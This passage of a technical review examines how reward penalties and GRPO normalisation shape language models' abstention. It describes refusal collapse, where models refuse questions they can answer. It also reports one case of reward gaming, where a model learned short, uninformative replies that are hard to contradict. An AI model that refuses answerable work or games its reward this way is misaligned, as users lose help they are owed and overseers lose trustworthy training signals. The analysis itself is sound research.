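| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8 / 8.2 / 6.1 | 15.9 / 78.9 / 5.2 |
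| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8 / 13.0 / 5.2 | 6.3 / 92.8 / 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9 / 34.4 / 2.8 | Refused 99.6% |

In mathematics, a penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one point. The same penalty in medicine removed more than a third of the right answers. At λ = 5, the mathematics model still answered 87% of problems, while the medical model answered about 7%. Much of this difference follows from the models' starting accuracy, since a model that is right half the time has few answers likely enough to be right to meet a threshold of 0.83. The medical model was right on 87% of the questions it did answer, so it was still selective about which ones it answered.

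Mohamadi and colleagues then took the problems each penalised model usually refused and checked how often the λ = 0 model, which almost never refuses, answered them correctly. If the refusals were random, the λ = 0 model would do as well on these problems as on the rest. On the 154 mathematics problems that the λ = 1 model refused, the λ = 0 model was right 33.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% overall. On the 2,020 refused medical questions, it was right 37.6% of the time, compared with 50.1% overall and 25% for random guessing among the four options. The medical refusals were more selective than random ones, but far less selective than the mathematical ones.

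Refusing became more wasteful in mathematics at λ = 10. The λ = 0 model solved 75.2% of the 878 problems that the λ = 10 model refused. Refusing them all still earned more reward than giving the λ = 0 model's answers would have, because at λ = 10 answering earns more than refusing only when accuracy is above about 91%. A user who was less concerned about errors than λ = 10 implies would have lost about 660 correct solutions.

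The medical models were still somewhat selective about what they answered on MedQA, a set of much longer questions about patients. At λ = 5, 85.7% of the answers given were right. At λ = 1, 56.6% were right, little better than the 52.5% for a model that never refuses. The λ = 1 model also answered 76% of these questions, compared with 54% of the shorter ones. The λ = 0 model was about equally accurate on both sets, so the longer format may have weakened the tendency to refuse.

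No single model scored best under every error penalty. In mathematics, the λ = 0 model averaged +0.89 per problem when errors had no penalty and −0.20 when each error lost 10 points. The λ = 10 model averaged +0.64 and +0.39 under the same two conditions. Models trained with neighbouring values of λ scored almost the same, so a developer needs only a rough idea of the right value. Mohamadi and colleagues selected each mathematics model's training checkpoint on the same problems they report, which may slightly inflate the scores. They also tried replacing the set of models with a single model given λ in its prompt, but its refusal rate changed much less with λ than the rate across the separate models did.

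A question that one model refuses can be passed to another that refuses less often. A chain of models running from λ = 10 down to λ = 1 solved 88.5% of the mathematics problems and got 6.9% wrong, with an average of 1.53 attempts per problem. Adding the λ = 0 model at the end raised the share solved to 90.0% and the share wrong to 10.0%, because that model answers every question the others refuse.

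In reasoning tasks, "I don't know" can also mean that the model ran out of space to reason. The puzzle prompt told the model to refuse if it could not reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). When Mohamadi and colleagues read 44 refusals, 59% cited time or effort, and only 14% followed reasoning that reached a logical dead end. Many of these refusals may therefore mean that the model stopped searching, which is useful for a reader to know but different from recognising a missing fact.

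### When refusing earns as much as a right answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a reward that, by the threshold rule, ought to make a model refuse everything. They took requests people had sent to chatbots and retrieved web pages about each one. A second language model then compared the whole response with those pages. Under this scheme, which they call a binary retrieval-augmented reward, the response earned 0 if anything in it contradicted the pages and 1 otherwise. The answer threshold is therefore 1, because a refusal contradicts nothing and earns the same reward as a fully correct answer.

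After training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused more often but still gave many wrong answers. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, refusals rose from about 8% to 55.2%, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, refusals rose from about 1% to 27.5%, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, and right answers fell from about 49% to 44%. When the prompt demanded a best guess, accuracy on both sets was slightly higher than before training, so the model had not forgotten the answers.

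Chen and colleagues attribute this outcome to the starting model and to the KL penalty, the part of the training objective that discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. Qwen3 already knew how to express uncertainty, and the smallest change that raises the reward is to keep the right answers and replace the wrong ones. The mathematics of the KL penalty makes this precise. If β is the strength of the penalty, the policy that best balances reward against drift is

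$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability that the reference model gives response $y$, and $r(y)$ is the reward. Right answers and refusals both earn 1, so their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor and the ratio between them does not change, while only wrong answers become less likely.

If the reference model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, refuses 2% of the time and is otherwise wrong, removing the wrong answers leaves a policy that is right about 97% of the time and refuses about 3% of the time. If the reference model never answers a question correctly but refuses 2% of the time, the new policy always refuses. The model becomes selective about which questions it answers, even though the reward is the same for a correct answer and a refusal.

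Training stopped well short of this ideal. The β for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.001, small enough that the ideal policy would give practically no wrong answers, but the trained model still got more than a quarter of PopQA wrong. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any of ten tests of general ability fell by more than 10%. Two of those tests were PopQA and GPQA with refusals ruled out, and the others covered instruction following, reasoning and programming. The result therefore shows that this reward can produce selective refusals over a limited run from a capable starting model, but not that the model would have stayed selective indefinitely. With a weaker KL penalty, the model learned to give very short, uninformative responses, which are also hard to contradict.

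### Frontier models

A warning in the prompt may not be enough to make a model refuse, even if the model has some idea of what it knows. Mohamadi and colleagues tested eleven large models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They offered "I don't know" as an answer and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for errors. On 1,273 medical questions, no model refused at any penalty, although error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. The models refused more on GPQA, where GPT-4o's refusals rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% at a penalty of 100. On one ambiguous arithmetic problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong number.

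Those models are now old, and newer ones do better on tests that subtract points for errors. The most useful of these tests is AA-Omniscience, which covers specialist knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, introduced it in November 2025. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the ternary reward with λ = 1.

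At launch, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The top score listed by Artificial Analysis was 33 in April 2026, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 44 by September, for GPT-6 Astra. In its latest results, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

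Some of that improvement comes from higher accuracy. In April, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but scored only 20, which implies that it got about 37% wrong and refused at most 6%. Claude Fable 5.1 now has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its score of 46 implies about 22% wrong. When GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of refusing about 86% of the time. The figure for Fable 5.1 is about 69%, which is better, but it still gives wrong answers more often than it refuses.

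A penalty of 1 is also lenient. If each error subtracted 3 points, Fable 5.1 would score only about 2, and at 9 points it would score far below a model that refused every question. Judging models only by how often they answer wrongly when they lack the right answer can instead favor those that refuse most questions. In September, the lowest such rate in the Artificial Analysis results, 1%, came from a model with about one billion parameters, which can achieve it only by refusing nearly everything it does not get right.

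Readers cannot tell from these scores whether developers used asymmetric rewards. Mohamadi and colleagues note that the reward functions behind frontier reasoning models are undocumented, citing OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's descriptions of their models from 2024 and 2025. Laboratories do not appear to have disclosed in their 2026 documents whether they reward refusals in training, or by how much. Twelve of the fifteen researchers on the *TruthRL* experiments worked at Meta, so at least one large developer has studied the method closely. But they experimented on open models and do not claim that Meta trains its products this way.

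### What the experiments have in common

Most of the evidence comes from open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion. Nearly all the test questions have one short answer that a grader can check. Apart from those of Mohamadi and colleagues, the ternary experiments use a λ close to 1. The highest refusal reward that Jha and colleagues tried corresponds to a λ of only about 1.9. A penalty suited to medical advice would be many times larger, but the medical models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained had almost stopped answering by λ = 5.

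The prompts in all four sets of experiments also told the model it could refuse, so the refusal rates may be higher than in ordinary conversation. The long-answer tests by Chen and colleagues are closer to normal use. When they asked for biographies, the average number of factual claims per response fell from 30.0 to 13.6 after training, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The trained model mostly left out false claims, but about a third of the claims it still made were wrong.

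## Does the training algorithm keep the difference between a small and a large penalty?

Often it does not, because GRPO in its usual form divides every advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group contains only two different rewards, for example when every response is a refusal or a wrong answer, this division cancels the size of the penalty, and the group produces the same update at λ = 9 as at λ = 1. The size of the penalty affects training only through groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals together.

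### How the size of the penalty cancels

Suppose that a share ρ of the responses in a group earns the higher reward $r_H$ and the rest earn the lower reward $r_L$. The mean and standard deviation are

$$\text{mean} = \rho\, r_H + (1-\rho)\, r_L, \qquad \text{std} = (r_H - r_L)\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$$

The better responses lie $(1-\rho)(r_H - r_L)$ above the mean, and the worse ones lie $\rho(r_H - r_L)$ below it. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor $r_H - r_L$ from both:

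$$A_H = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_L = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

Only the share ρ is left. He and colleagues derived this result for error penalties, and *SPPO* (2026) derives the same two expressions for rewards of 0 and 1. Take a group of eight responses with two refusals and six wrong answers:

| | λ = 1 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a refusal / wrong answer | 0 / −1 | 0 / −9 |
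| Mean reward | −0.75 | −6.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| Advantages with the division | +1.73 / −0.58 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| Advantages without it | +0.75 / −0.25 | +6.75 / −2.25 |

When a group contains right answers, wrong answers and refusals, the algorithm keeps part of the difference. The first section's group of eight has two right answers, five wrong answers and one refusal. The refusal's advantage is +0.44 at λ = 1 and +1.15 at λ = 9, so the larger penalty reinforces refusing more strongly.

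Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation preserves the difference between a small and a large penalty, because these steps only shift and scale the rewards and so leave the answer threshold unchanged. But the threshold is lost when a group contains only two different rewards, because it depends on where the refusal reward lies between the rewards for correct and wrong answers.

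How much of the designed penalty reaches the model therefore depends on how often a group contains all three outcomes. In training runs by He and colleagues with eight responses per question, such groups were rare from the start and became rarer. Groups in which all responses received the same reward, which produce no update, eventually dominated, and most of the others had two different rewards. A group of two responses can never contain all three outcomes. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that the division then keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

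Training usually loses only part of the difference between a small and a large penalty. Wei and colleagues, who also used GRPO, saw refusals on CRAG more than double when they raised the refusal reward. If they divided by the standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, the change must have come from groups containing correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, because the ranking of the three outcomes stayed the same. Developers with a single fixed penalty can also raise λ until the model refuses as often as they want. That doesn't work for a model that has to respond to a different penalty in each prompt.

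### Explicit Risk Thresholding

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model to follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Their method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, draws a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 for each training question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident and states the ternary reward used in training, in which a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. A user could then ask the same model for caution on a medical question and for a best guess on a quiz.

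Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on competition mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition. The model gave fewer wrong answers as training went on, but the threshold in the prompt made little difference to how often it refused or answered wrongly. Even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, it refused so often that its accuracy tended to fall below that of a model trained with an ordinary binary reward. At t = 1 it still gave wrong answers. They then turned to methods that score the model's stated confidence.

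They blamed a "noisy optimization landscape", in which the threshold changes with every question and the model struggles to learn one consistent strategy. Mohamadi et al., who had also found that one model responded weakly to a penalty in its prompt, suggested that a single model lacks the capacity to optimise for every penalty at once, so it learns one level of risk-taking. He et al. proposed that GRPO had removed most of the information about the penalty before the update reached the model.

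If capacity is the problem, developers need larger models or a separate model for each penalty, but if the division is the problem, they need to change one line of the training code.

### Removing the division

He et al., at the Chinese company ByteDance, tested their explanation with a method called RLEC. It subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a larger penalty increases the magnitude of the advantage.

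This creates a new difficulty. At a target accuracy p of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, while at a target of 0.1 it loses only 0.11. Questions with high targets can then dominate the updates and drown out what the model should learn from lower targets. The size of the updates also jumps about, depending on how many high-target questions happen to be in a batch. RLEC therefore multiplies all the rewards for a question by $(1-p)^b$, where b controls how strongly the rewards shrink at high targets. The table shows the rewards for a right and a wrong answer:

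| Target p | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1 / −0.11 | +0.95 / −0.11 | +0.9 / −0.1 |
| 0.5 | +1 / −1 | +0.71 / −0.71 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| 0.9 | +1 / −9 | +0.32 / −2.85 | +0.1 / −0.9 |

A refusal always earns 0, so each row has the same answer threshold in every column. The columns differ in how strongly training distinguishes the targets. In the group with two refusals and six wrong answers, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the advantages by 9 when b is 0, by about 4 when b is 0.5, and by 1.8 when b is 1. Lowering b makes the signal clearer but less stable. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1 during training, so that the model learns to distinguish the targets early and training becomes more stable later.

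He et al. trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 15,000 competition mathematics problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions. Each HotpotQA question came with eight paragraphs of text, which sometimes lacked one or both of the relevant paragraphs. Most prompts contained a random target of up to 0.9. The rest contained a target of 0, which required the model to answer.

Averaged over eight test sets, the RLEC model refused about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained with a binary reward, with the fixed ternary reward of Wei and colleagues, or with Explicit Risk Thresholding hardly changed with the target. At a target of 0, the RLEC model got 57.4% of all test questions right and the binary-reward model got 58.2%, so learning to refuse had not noticeably reduced the RLEC model's ability.

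Accuracy was 81%, still well short of the 90% target, and the shortfall varied greatly by subject. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the model solved 70.5% when it had to answer everything, but when it could refuse, its answers met essentially every accuracy target up to 90%. It must have refused mainly problems that it would have got wrong.

On SimpleQA-Verified, a version of the SimpleQA factual questions, accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the target, almost the same as the 39 points for the binary reward. The model refused more of these questions, which halved its losses, but it would have scored higher by refusing them all. A 30-billion-parameter version had the same weakness. Restoring the penalty's effect gives the model a reason to be selective but no way to identify which remembered facts are wrong.

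Two comparisons suggest that the division was responsible. When He and colleagues put the division back into RLEC, the refusal rates at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 became nearly identical. They also ran a version with b fixed at 0, which differs from Explicit Risk Thresholding only in omitting the division. That model learned to distinguish the targets fairly early, although its refusal rate fluctuated sharply.

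The 4-billion-parameter model therefore had enough capacity to respond to the target, and random targets did not prevent it from learning. Short training is also an unlikely explanation. Wu and colleagues reported results for the first 60 updates, but when He and colleagues repeated the method for nearly 600, it failed in the same way. Capacity may still limit how well one model handles every target, since He and colleagues did not compare RLEC with models trained separately for each target.

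Using larger groups did not solve the problem. In Explicit Risk Thresholding, He and colleagues doubled the group size to 16, which roughly doubled the computation needed to generate responses. On HotpotQA, groups with all three outcomes still disappeared quickly. More of these groups remained on the mathematics problems, but the model's refusal rates at different targets still largely overlapped.

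The evidence for gradually raising b is weaker. With b fixed at 1, the model failed to distinguish the targets. With b fixed at 0.5, it distinguished them only after about 400 updates. It still ended with a slightly better overall score than the model with the gradual increase (0.222 compared with 0.214, where refusing everything scores 0), as did the model with b fixed at 0, which also scored 0.222. He and colleagues preferred the gradual increase because it kept slightly more accuracy when the model had to answer everything. They trained each version only once, so differences this small could be chance.

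### When every penalty acts like a penalty of 1

The division can also move the answer threshold. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, worked out what happens on a question that the model nearly always refuses. Most groups then contain only refusals and produce no update. The remaining groups usually contain a single answer, with reward r, among G − 1 refusals with reward 0. The mean is r/G and the standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the answer's advantage is

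$$A = \text{sign}(r)\sqrt{G-1}$$

When one response in a group of eight answers and the other seven abstain, the answer's normalized advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the wrong answer lost 1 point or 100. On average, training therefore makes answering more likely whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5, instead of above λ/(1+λ), the threshold that a penalty of λ was meant to set.

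At λ = 4.5, the designed threshold is 0.82. If the model's chance q of being right is 0.7, answering earns 0.7 − 4.5 × 0.3 = −0.65 on average, so the model should refuse. But the answer's average advantage is (0.7 − 0.3) × 2.65 = +1.06, so training pushes the model to answer. This happens for every q between 0.50 and 0.82. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average advantage has the same sign as the average reward, and the threshold stays at 0.82.

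Lenient penalties produce the opposite error. At λ = 1/3, the penalty is designed to make the model refuse only when q is below 0.25, but on questions the model rarely answers, the division leads it to refuse whenever q is below 0.5.

When the model answers more often, groups contain both right and wrong answers, and λ again affects the direction of the update. For a question with q between 0.50 and 0.82, training makes answers less frequent while they are common and more frequent once they are rare. Che and colleagues show that the answer rate settles roughly in proportion to 1/G, where G is the number of responses per question. Developers usually choose G based on cost, so that choice largely determines how often the model answers these questions.

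This analysis treats each answer to a question as an independent draw with probability q of being right. That fits mathematics problems on which a model sometimes makes mistakes. It fits factual recall less well, because a model that misremembers a date may give the same wrong date every time. If a model always gives the same answer when it doesn't refuse, each group can contain right answers or wrong answers alongside refusals, but not both.

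For a given share of refusals, the two-reward formula gives right answers in such groups a positive advantage equal in size to the negative advantage of wrong ones. If the model cannot tell the questions it remembers correctly from the ones it misremembers, training therefore favours answering whenever more than half of the answers are right. The effective penalty for these questions is 1, however often the model answers.

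Che and colleagues checked their result by averaging the update over every possible group, and the two agreed to three decimal places at λ = 1, 2, 4.5 and 9. They also trained a four-parameter component to decide whether to answer, using a fixed signal from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and answers graded in advance. With groups of 64 or 256, the size of the penalty made no difference once answers were rare.

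Their experiments on complete language models used an algorithm without the division, because they were studying a different failure. They have therefore not shown a complete model learning to answer in the 0.50–0.82 range. Their analysis also omits some common features of GRPO, such as the limit on how far one update can move the model.

Che and colleagues say that the experiments of Wei and colleagues and of Pan and colleagues worked partly because the designed penalty was already 1, so replacing it with 1 changed nothing. Success at λ = 1 is therefore weak evidence that the same training code would preserve a penalty of 9.

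### Overconfidence about chance outcomes

The clearest evidence that the division does harm comes from a task without refusals. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of events that depend partly on chance, such as the result of a biological experiment. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model reports the true probability, because a confident wrong prediction loses far more than a confident right one gains.

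Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and half the responses in a group predict 0.7 while the other half predict 0.9. If the event happens, the 0.9 prediction earns 0.25 more. If it doesn't, the 0.9 prediction earns 1.10 less. Subtracting only the mean gives the 0.9 prediction an average advantage of 0.7 × 0.126 − 0.3 × 0.549 = −0.08, so training correctly discourages it. Also dividing by the standard deviation makes the small gain and the large loss the same size, +1 and −1. The average advantage is then 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training encourages the overconfident prediction.

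Bereket and Leskovec saw this in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability. With standard GRPO, predictions moved to 0.01, the lowest available value, for every category with a true probability below 0.5, and to 0.99, the highest, for every category above 0.5. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.239 with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards and 0.002 without it.

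They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The gap was 0.292 when GRPO divided by the group's standard deviation and 0.036 when it did not. PPO and another algorithm that does not use this division did about as well as GRPO without it.

A developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence. When Bereket and Leskovec counted any prediction above 0.5 as a "yes", the gene model was right 67% of the time with the division and 68% without it.

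*AlphaBet* (2026) reports the same pattern in event forecasts by GLM-4.5-Air, an open model. The division made the forecasts too extreme under two different scoring rules but did not significantly change how often the model's top choice was right.

### Reasons to keep the division

Dividing by the standard deviation helps the model learn from rare successes on hard questions. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the responses are right and about 0.1 when only 1% are, so the division multiplies the update by 2 in the first case and by about 10 in the second. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes the division as an adaptive step size.

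Removing the division by the standard deviation did no clear harm in tests by He and colleagues. With a binary reward, the 4-billion-parameter model got 58.2% of all test questions right without the division and 58.5% with it. Some variants of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, already leave it out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that the three algorithms have different objectives because of how they treat the standard deviation, not because they subtract the mean.

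Removing the division can be riskier when a model trains on several rewards at once. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right output format. Averaged over five runs, models trained with standard GRPO produced the right format 76% of the time, while those trained without the division never did. Accuracy was similar, at about 30% and 29%. Developers who train with ternary rewards often penalise bad formatting too, so if they remove the division to preserve λ, they need to check that the model still writes answers in a form the grader can read.

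## Why can a penalty make a model refuse everything, and what prevents it?

A penalty can cause refusal collapse if, early in training, answering earns less on average than refusing. The updates then make refusals more likely even on questions the model can answer, because the same parameters control refusals on all questions. Once every response to a question is a refusal, all the advantages are zero and the rewards can no longer correct the mistake. Developers can lower the risk by raising the model's accuracy before they penalise errors, or by making the refusal reward depend on how hard each question is for the model.

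### How refusals take over

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions with the ternary reward at λ = 1. Refusals rose quickly in the first updates while right answers fell. Accuracy dropped early at batch sizes of 64, 128 and 256, and at 64 the model soon refused every question.

To find the cause, they drew a group of eight responses to each question from the Llama model and from Qwen2.5-7B. A model can learn when to refuse only from groups that contain both refusals and answers. In most of those groups, every answer was wrong.

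In such a group, a refusal always has a positive advantage because it earns more than every other response. A single refusal among seven wrong answers has an advantage of +2.65, the highest value possible in a group of eight, so the first refusals on a hard question get very strong reinforcement. The designers want this when the model cannot answer the question, but it does harm when the habit of refusing spreads to questions the model can answer.

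When the model refuses every question in every response, the rewards no longer produce any update. The KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, might get it to answer again.

### Why the KL penalty does not bring the answers back

Che and colleagues explain this by treating the choice between answering and refusing as a gate. The model answers with probability

$$\sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

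where v is a number that the model computes from the question. At v = 0 it answers half the time. A large positive v means that it nearly always answers, and a large negative v means that it nearly always refuses.

A refusal earns 0, and an answer earns m = q − λ(1 − q) on average, so the expected reward is σ(v) × m. Training changes v in proportion to the slope of this expected reward, which is σ′(v) × m, where σ′(v) = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). The KL penalty, with strength β, pulls v back towards its starting value v₀. Che and colleagues show that this pull contains the same factor, so the total push on v is

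$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

As answers become rare, σ′(v) shrinks towards zero and weakens both the reward's push and the KL penalty's pull. The table shows the pull on a model that answered 88% of the time before training:

| Probability of answering | σ′(v) | Distance from v₀ | Pull of the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.50β |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 6.6 | 0.065β |
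| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 11.2 | 0.0011β |

The distance grows as the model drifts away, but the factor in front shrinks much faster.

The KL penalty also does little to discourage refusing everything. For the same model, the full penalty is −ln(0.12) × β, or about 2.1β. Che and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.001 to 0.05, so refusing everything lowers the reward by at most about 0.1 of a point, much less than a single wrong answer does. The penalty can even encourage refusing, because the model is penalized for changes in the content of its answers only when it answers.

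A KL penalty measured from the reference model to the trained one would prevent the answers from disappearing, because it grows without limit as they become rarer. Standard training measures the penalty in the opposite direction. A bonus for varied output, another common safeguard, fades in the same way as the usual KL penalty.

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier, the KL penalty seemed to help the model refuse selectively. That explanation applies to the policy that best balances reward against drift. Che and colleagues study how the policy changes during training, which may not reach that best policy in any reasonable time.

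### Three conditions for collapse

The shrinking factor alone is not enough to cause collapse. If every question had its own v, training would move each v towards v₀ + m/β. With a small β, that target is positive for nearly every question worth answering and negative for nearly all the rest, so the model would end up making the right decision on nearly all of them.

In the models that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse requires three conditions. First, answering everything must lose reward on average, which means that average q is below the answer threshold. Second, the model must compute v for all questions through the same limited internal readout, so that it cannot quickly raise v for some questions and lower it for others. Third, refusal must be a discrete action. Having the model report its confidence instead of refusing, as the next section describes, removes the third condition.

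Suppose the model answers every question in the earlier example, where q = 0.9 for half the questions and q = 0.2 for the other half. At λ = 4.5, its average reward is −1.475. If both halves share a readout, and so one value of v, training pushes v in proportion to that average, and the model stops answering the easier questions along with the harder ones.

Che and colleagues simulated this mix with a four-parameter readout that could partly tell the two halves apart. With the strongest signal they tried, the best policy would have answered 46.9% of questions, but after 10,000 units of training time the model was still more likely to refuse than to answer on every question. At λ = 1, answering everything earns +0.1 on average, and the simulated model did not collapse into refusing everything.

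Even when answering every question loses points on average, the model does not always get stuck refusing everything. At λ = 3.5, a model that answers everything in this mix loses about 1 point per question, yet the simulated model was answering some questions within 10 units of training time. At λ = 4.5, it took 33,000 units to start answering some questions at one signal strength and more than 10 million at two others. Real models can also become accurate enough to gain points by answering before they learn to refuse everything, as Bottman and Oblomkov's did at λ = 2.9.

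### Why the reward rises while the answers disappear

Refusal collapse can look like successful training. If the model cannot separate the two halves of the example, its mean reward is −1.475 multiplied by coverage:

| Coverage | Mean reward at λ = 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 88% | −1.30 |
| 10% | −0.15 |
| 1% | −0.015 |
| 0% | 0 |

The reward rises throughout training and levels off just below zero. A model that answered only the easier half would earn +0.225, but a developer couldn't tell this from the curve. They would also have to track coverage, preferably on questions that the model could answer before training.

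The shape of the curve follows from the gate. Let p be the probability of answering and D the average loss per answer. When p is small, σ′(v) is close to p, so v falls at a rate of about Dp. A change in v changes p by about p times as much. Together these give

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx -D\,p^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p(t)} \approx \frac{1}{p(0)} + D\,t$$

Ten times as much training therefore leaves about a tenth as many answers. Che and colleagues prove a version of this for the four-parameter readout, where the mean reward approaches zero roughly as 1/t.

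The collapse is not necessarily permanent. The few remaining answers increasingly come from questions that the model is likely to get right, and eventually they earn a positive reward on average. Training then starts to make the model answer more often. Because updates are small by this stage, recovery time grows exponentially with how far the readout has to change, and the model may not recover until long after a normal training run would have ended.

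Some versions of GRPO, such as DAPO, discard groups in which every response earns the same reward and sample new ones until enough groups are mixed. This doesn't solve the problem, because the all-refusal groups that dominate in a collapsed model already have zero advantages, and discarding them leaves the average effect of each generated response unchanged. If each group has eight responses and the model answers 0.1% of the time, only about one group in 125 contains an answer, so each update needs about 125 times as many responses. The KL penalty acts once per update, so it becomes about 125 times weaker relative to the number of responses.

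### A test on questions the model could still answer

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. They mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, in proportions that made answering every question lose reward. The model had to begin each response with either a token that led to an answer or one that refused and ended the response. This let them read the exact probability of answering from the model's first-token probabilities. The training algorithm did not divide by the standard deviation, so the distortion described in the previous section could not have caused a collapse.

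They tracked 500 questions outside the training data that the model answered with high accuracy. In all three training runs, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates, and by update 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

When Che and colleagues forced the model to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time throughout training, so it had not forgotten the answers. In each run, at least 432 of the 500 questions also passed a strict statistical test that accuracy was still above the answer threshold.

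A control run for each seed omitted the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions but was otherwise identical, including the KL penalty and the random numbers. The median probability of answering in these control runs was 1.000 at every check. The penalties on questions the model could not answer had therefore caused it to refuse answerable questions in the original runs.

At the end of the collapsed runs, the size of the reward's gradient, which determines how strongly the reward changes the model, was zero, compared with 108 in the control at the same update. The KL penalty's gradient on the gate was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. These results match the theory, which predicts that both gradients vanish.

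A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates. This model was more cautious to begin with, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates. Between updates 6,300 and 7,900, it started answering again, and the median probability reached 1.0. The mean was only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it had been able to answer.

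Unlike in this experiment, models in ordinary training usually refuse in free text, often after some reasoning, and no single token settles the decision. The experiment also used two models from the same family, Qwen2.5, and data built so that answering every question would lose reward. The proof covers a simpler model than a full transformer, in which the same parameters produce both answers and refusals. The experiment shows that a full model can collapse in this way, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

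### Why some models do not collapse

Che and colleagues suggest a reason, besides the penalty of 1, why refusals did not take over in the *TruthRL* experiments of Wei and colleagues. Documents in the prompt made the questions easier, so a model that answered every question may not have lost reward.

The published results support this explanation. Before training, the Llama model answered 53% of the CRAG test questions correctly when given documents, just above the threshold of 0.5. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the same model answered NaturalQuestions from memory and got only 41% right. Answering every question therefore gained reward in the first experiment and lost it in the second. The experiments also differed in prompts and training data, so this comparison is only suggestive. The theory also does not explain why the collapse was worst at the smallest batch size.

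At λ = 1, a model whose accuracy is below the threshold does not always collapse into refusing everything. Mohamadi and colleagues' medical model was right about half the time and still answered more than half the questions after training. But the theory does predict the collapse of their logic-puzzle model at λ = 20, because a large penalty makes answering every question earn less reward on average than refusing.

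### KARL: accuracy first, then refusals

KARL, a method from Gao and colleagues, rewards refusals only when none of the eight responses in a group is right. Refusals then earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. If at least one response is right, right answers earn +1, and wrong answers and refusals both earn −1.

A refusal therefore earns +1 only when none of the other seven responses is right. If those seven are all attempted answers, the probability of this is (1 − q)⁷, and refusing has the higher expected reward when

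$$(1-q)^7 > q$$

This holds when q is below about 0.20, a much lower threshold than the ternary reward's 0.5.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the KARL reward and the other half use a binary reward, under which every response in a group of only wrong answers and refusals has zero advantage. The model can then become more accurate before refusals take over, without forgetting how to refuse. In the second stage, all questions use the KARL reward.

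The table gives the percentages of right, refused and wrong answers. Training used only NaturalQuestions. BioASQ contains biomedical questions.

| Model and test set | Before training | Ternary reward | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
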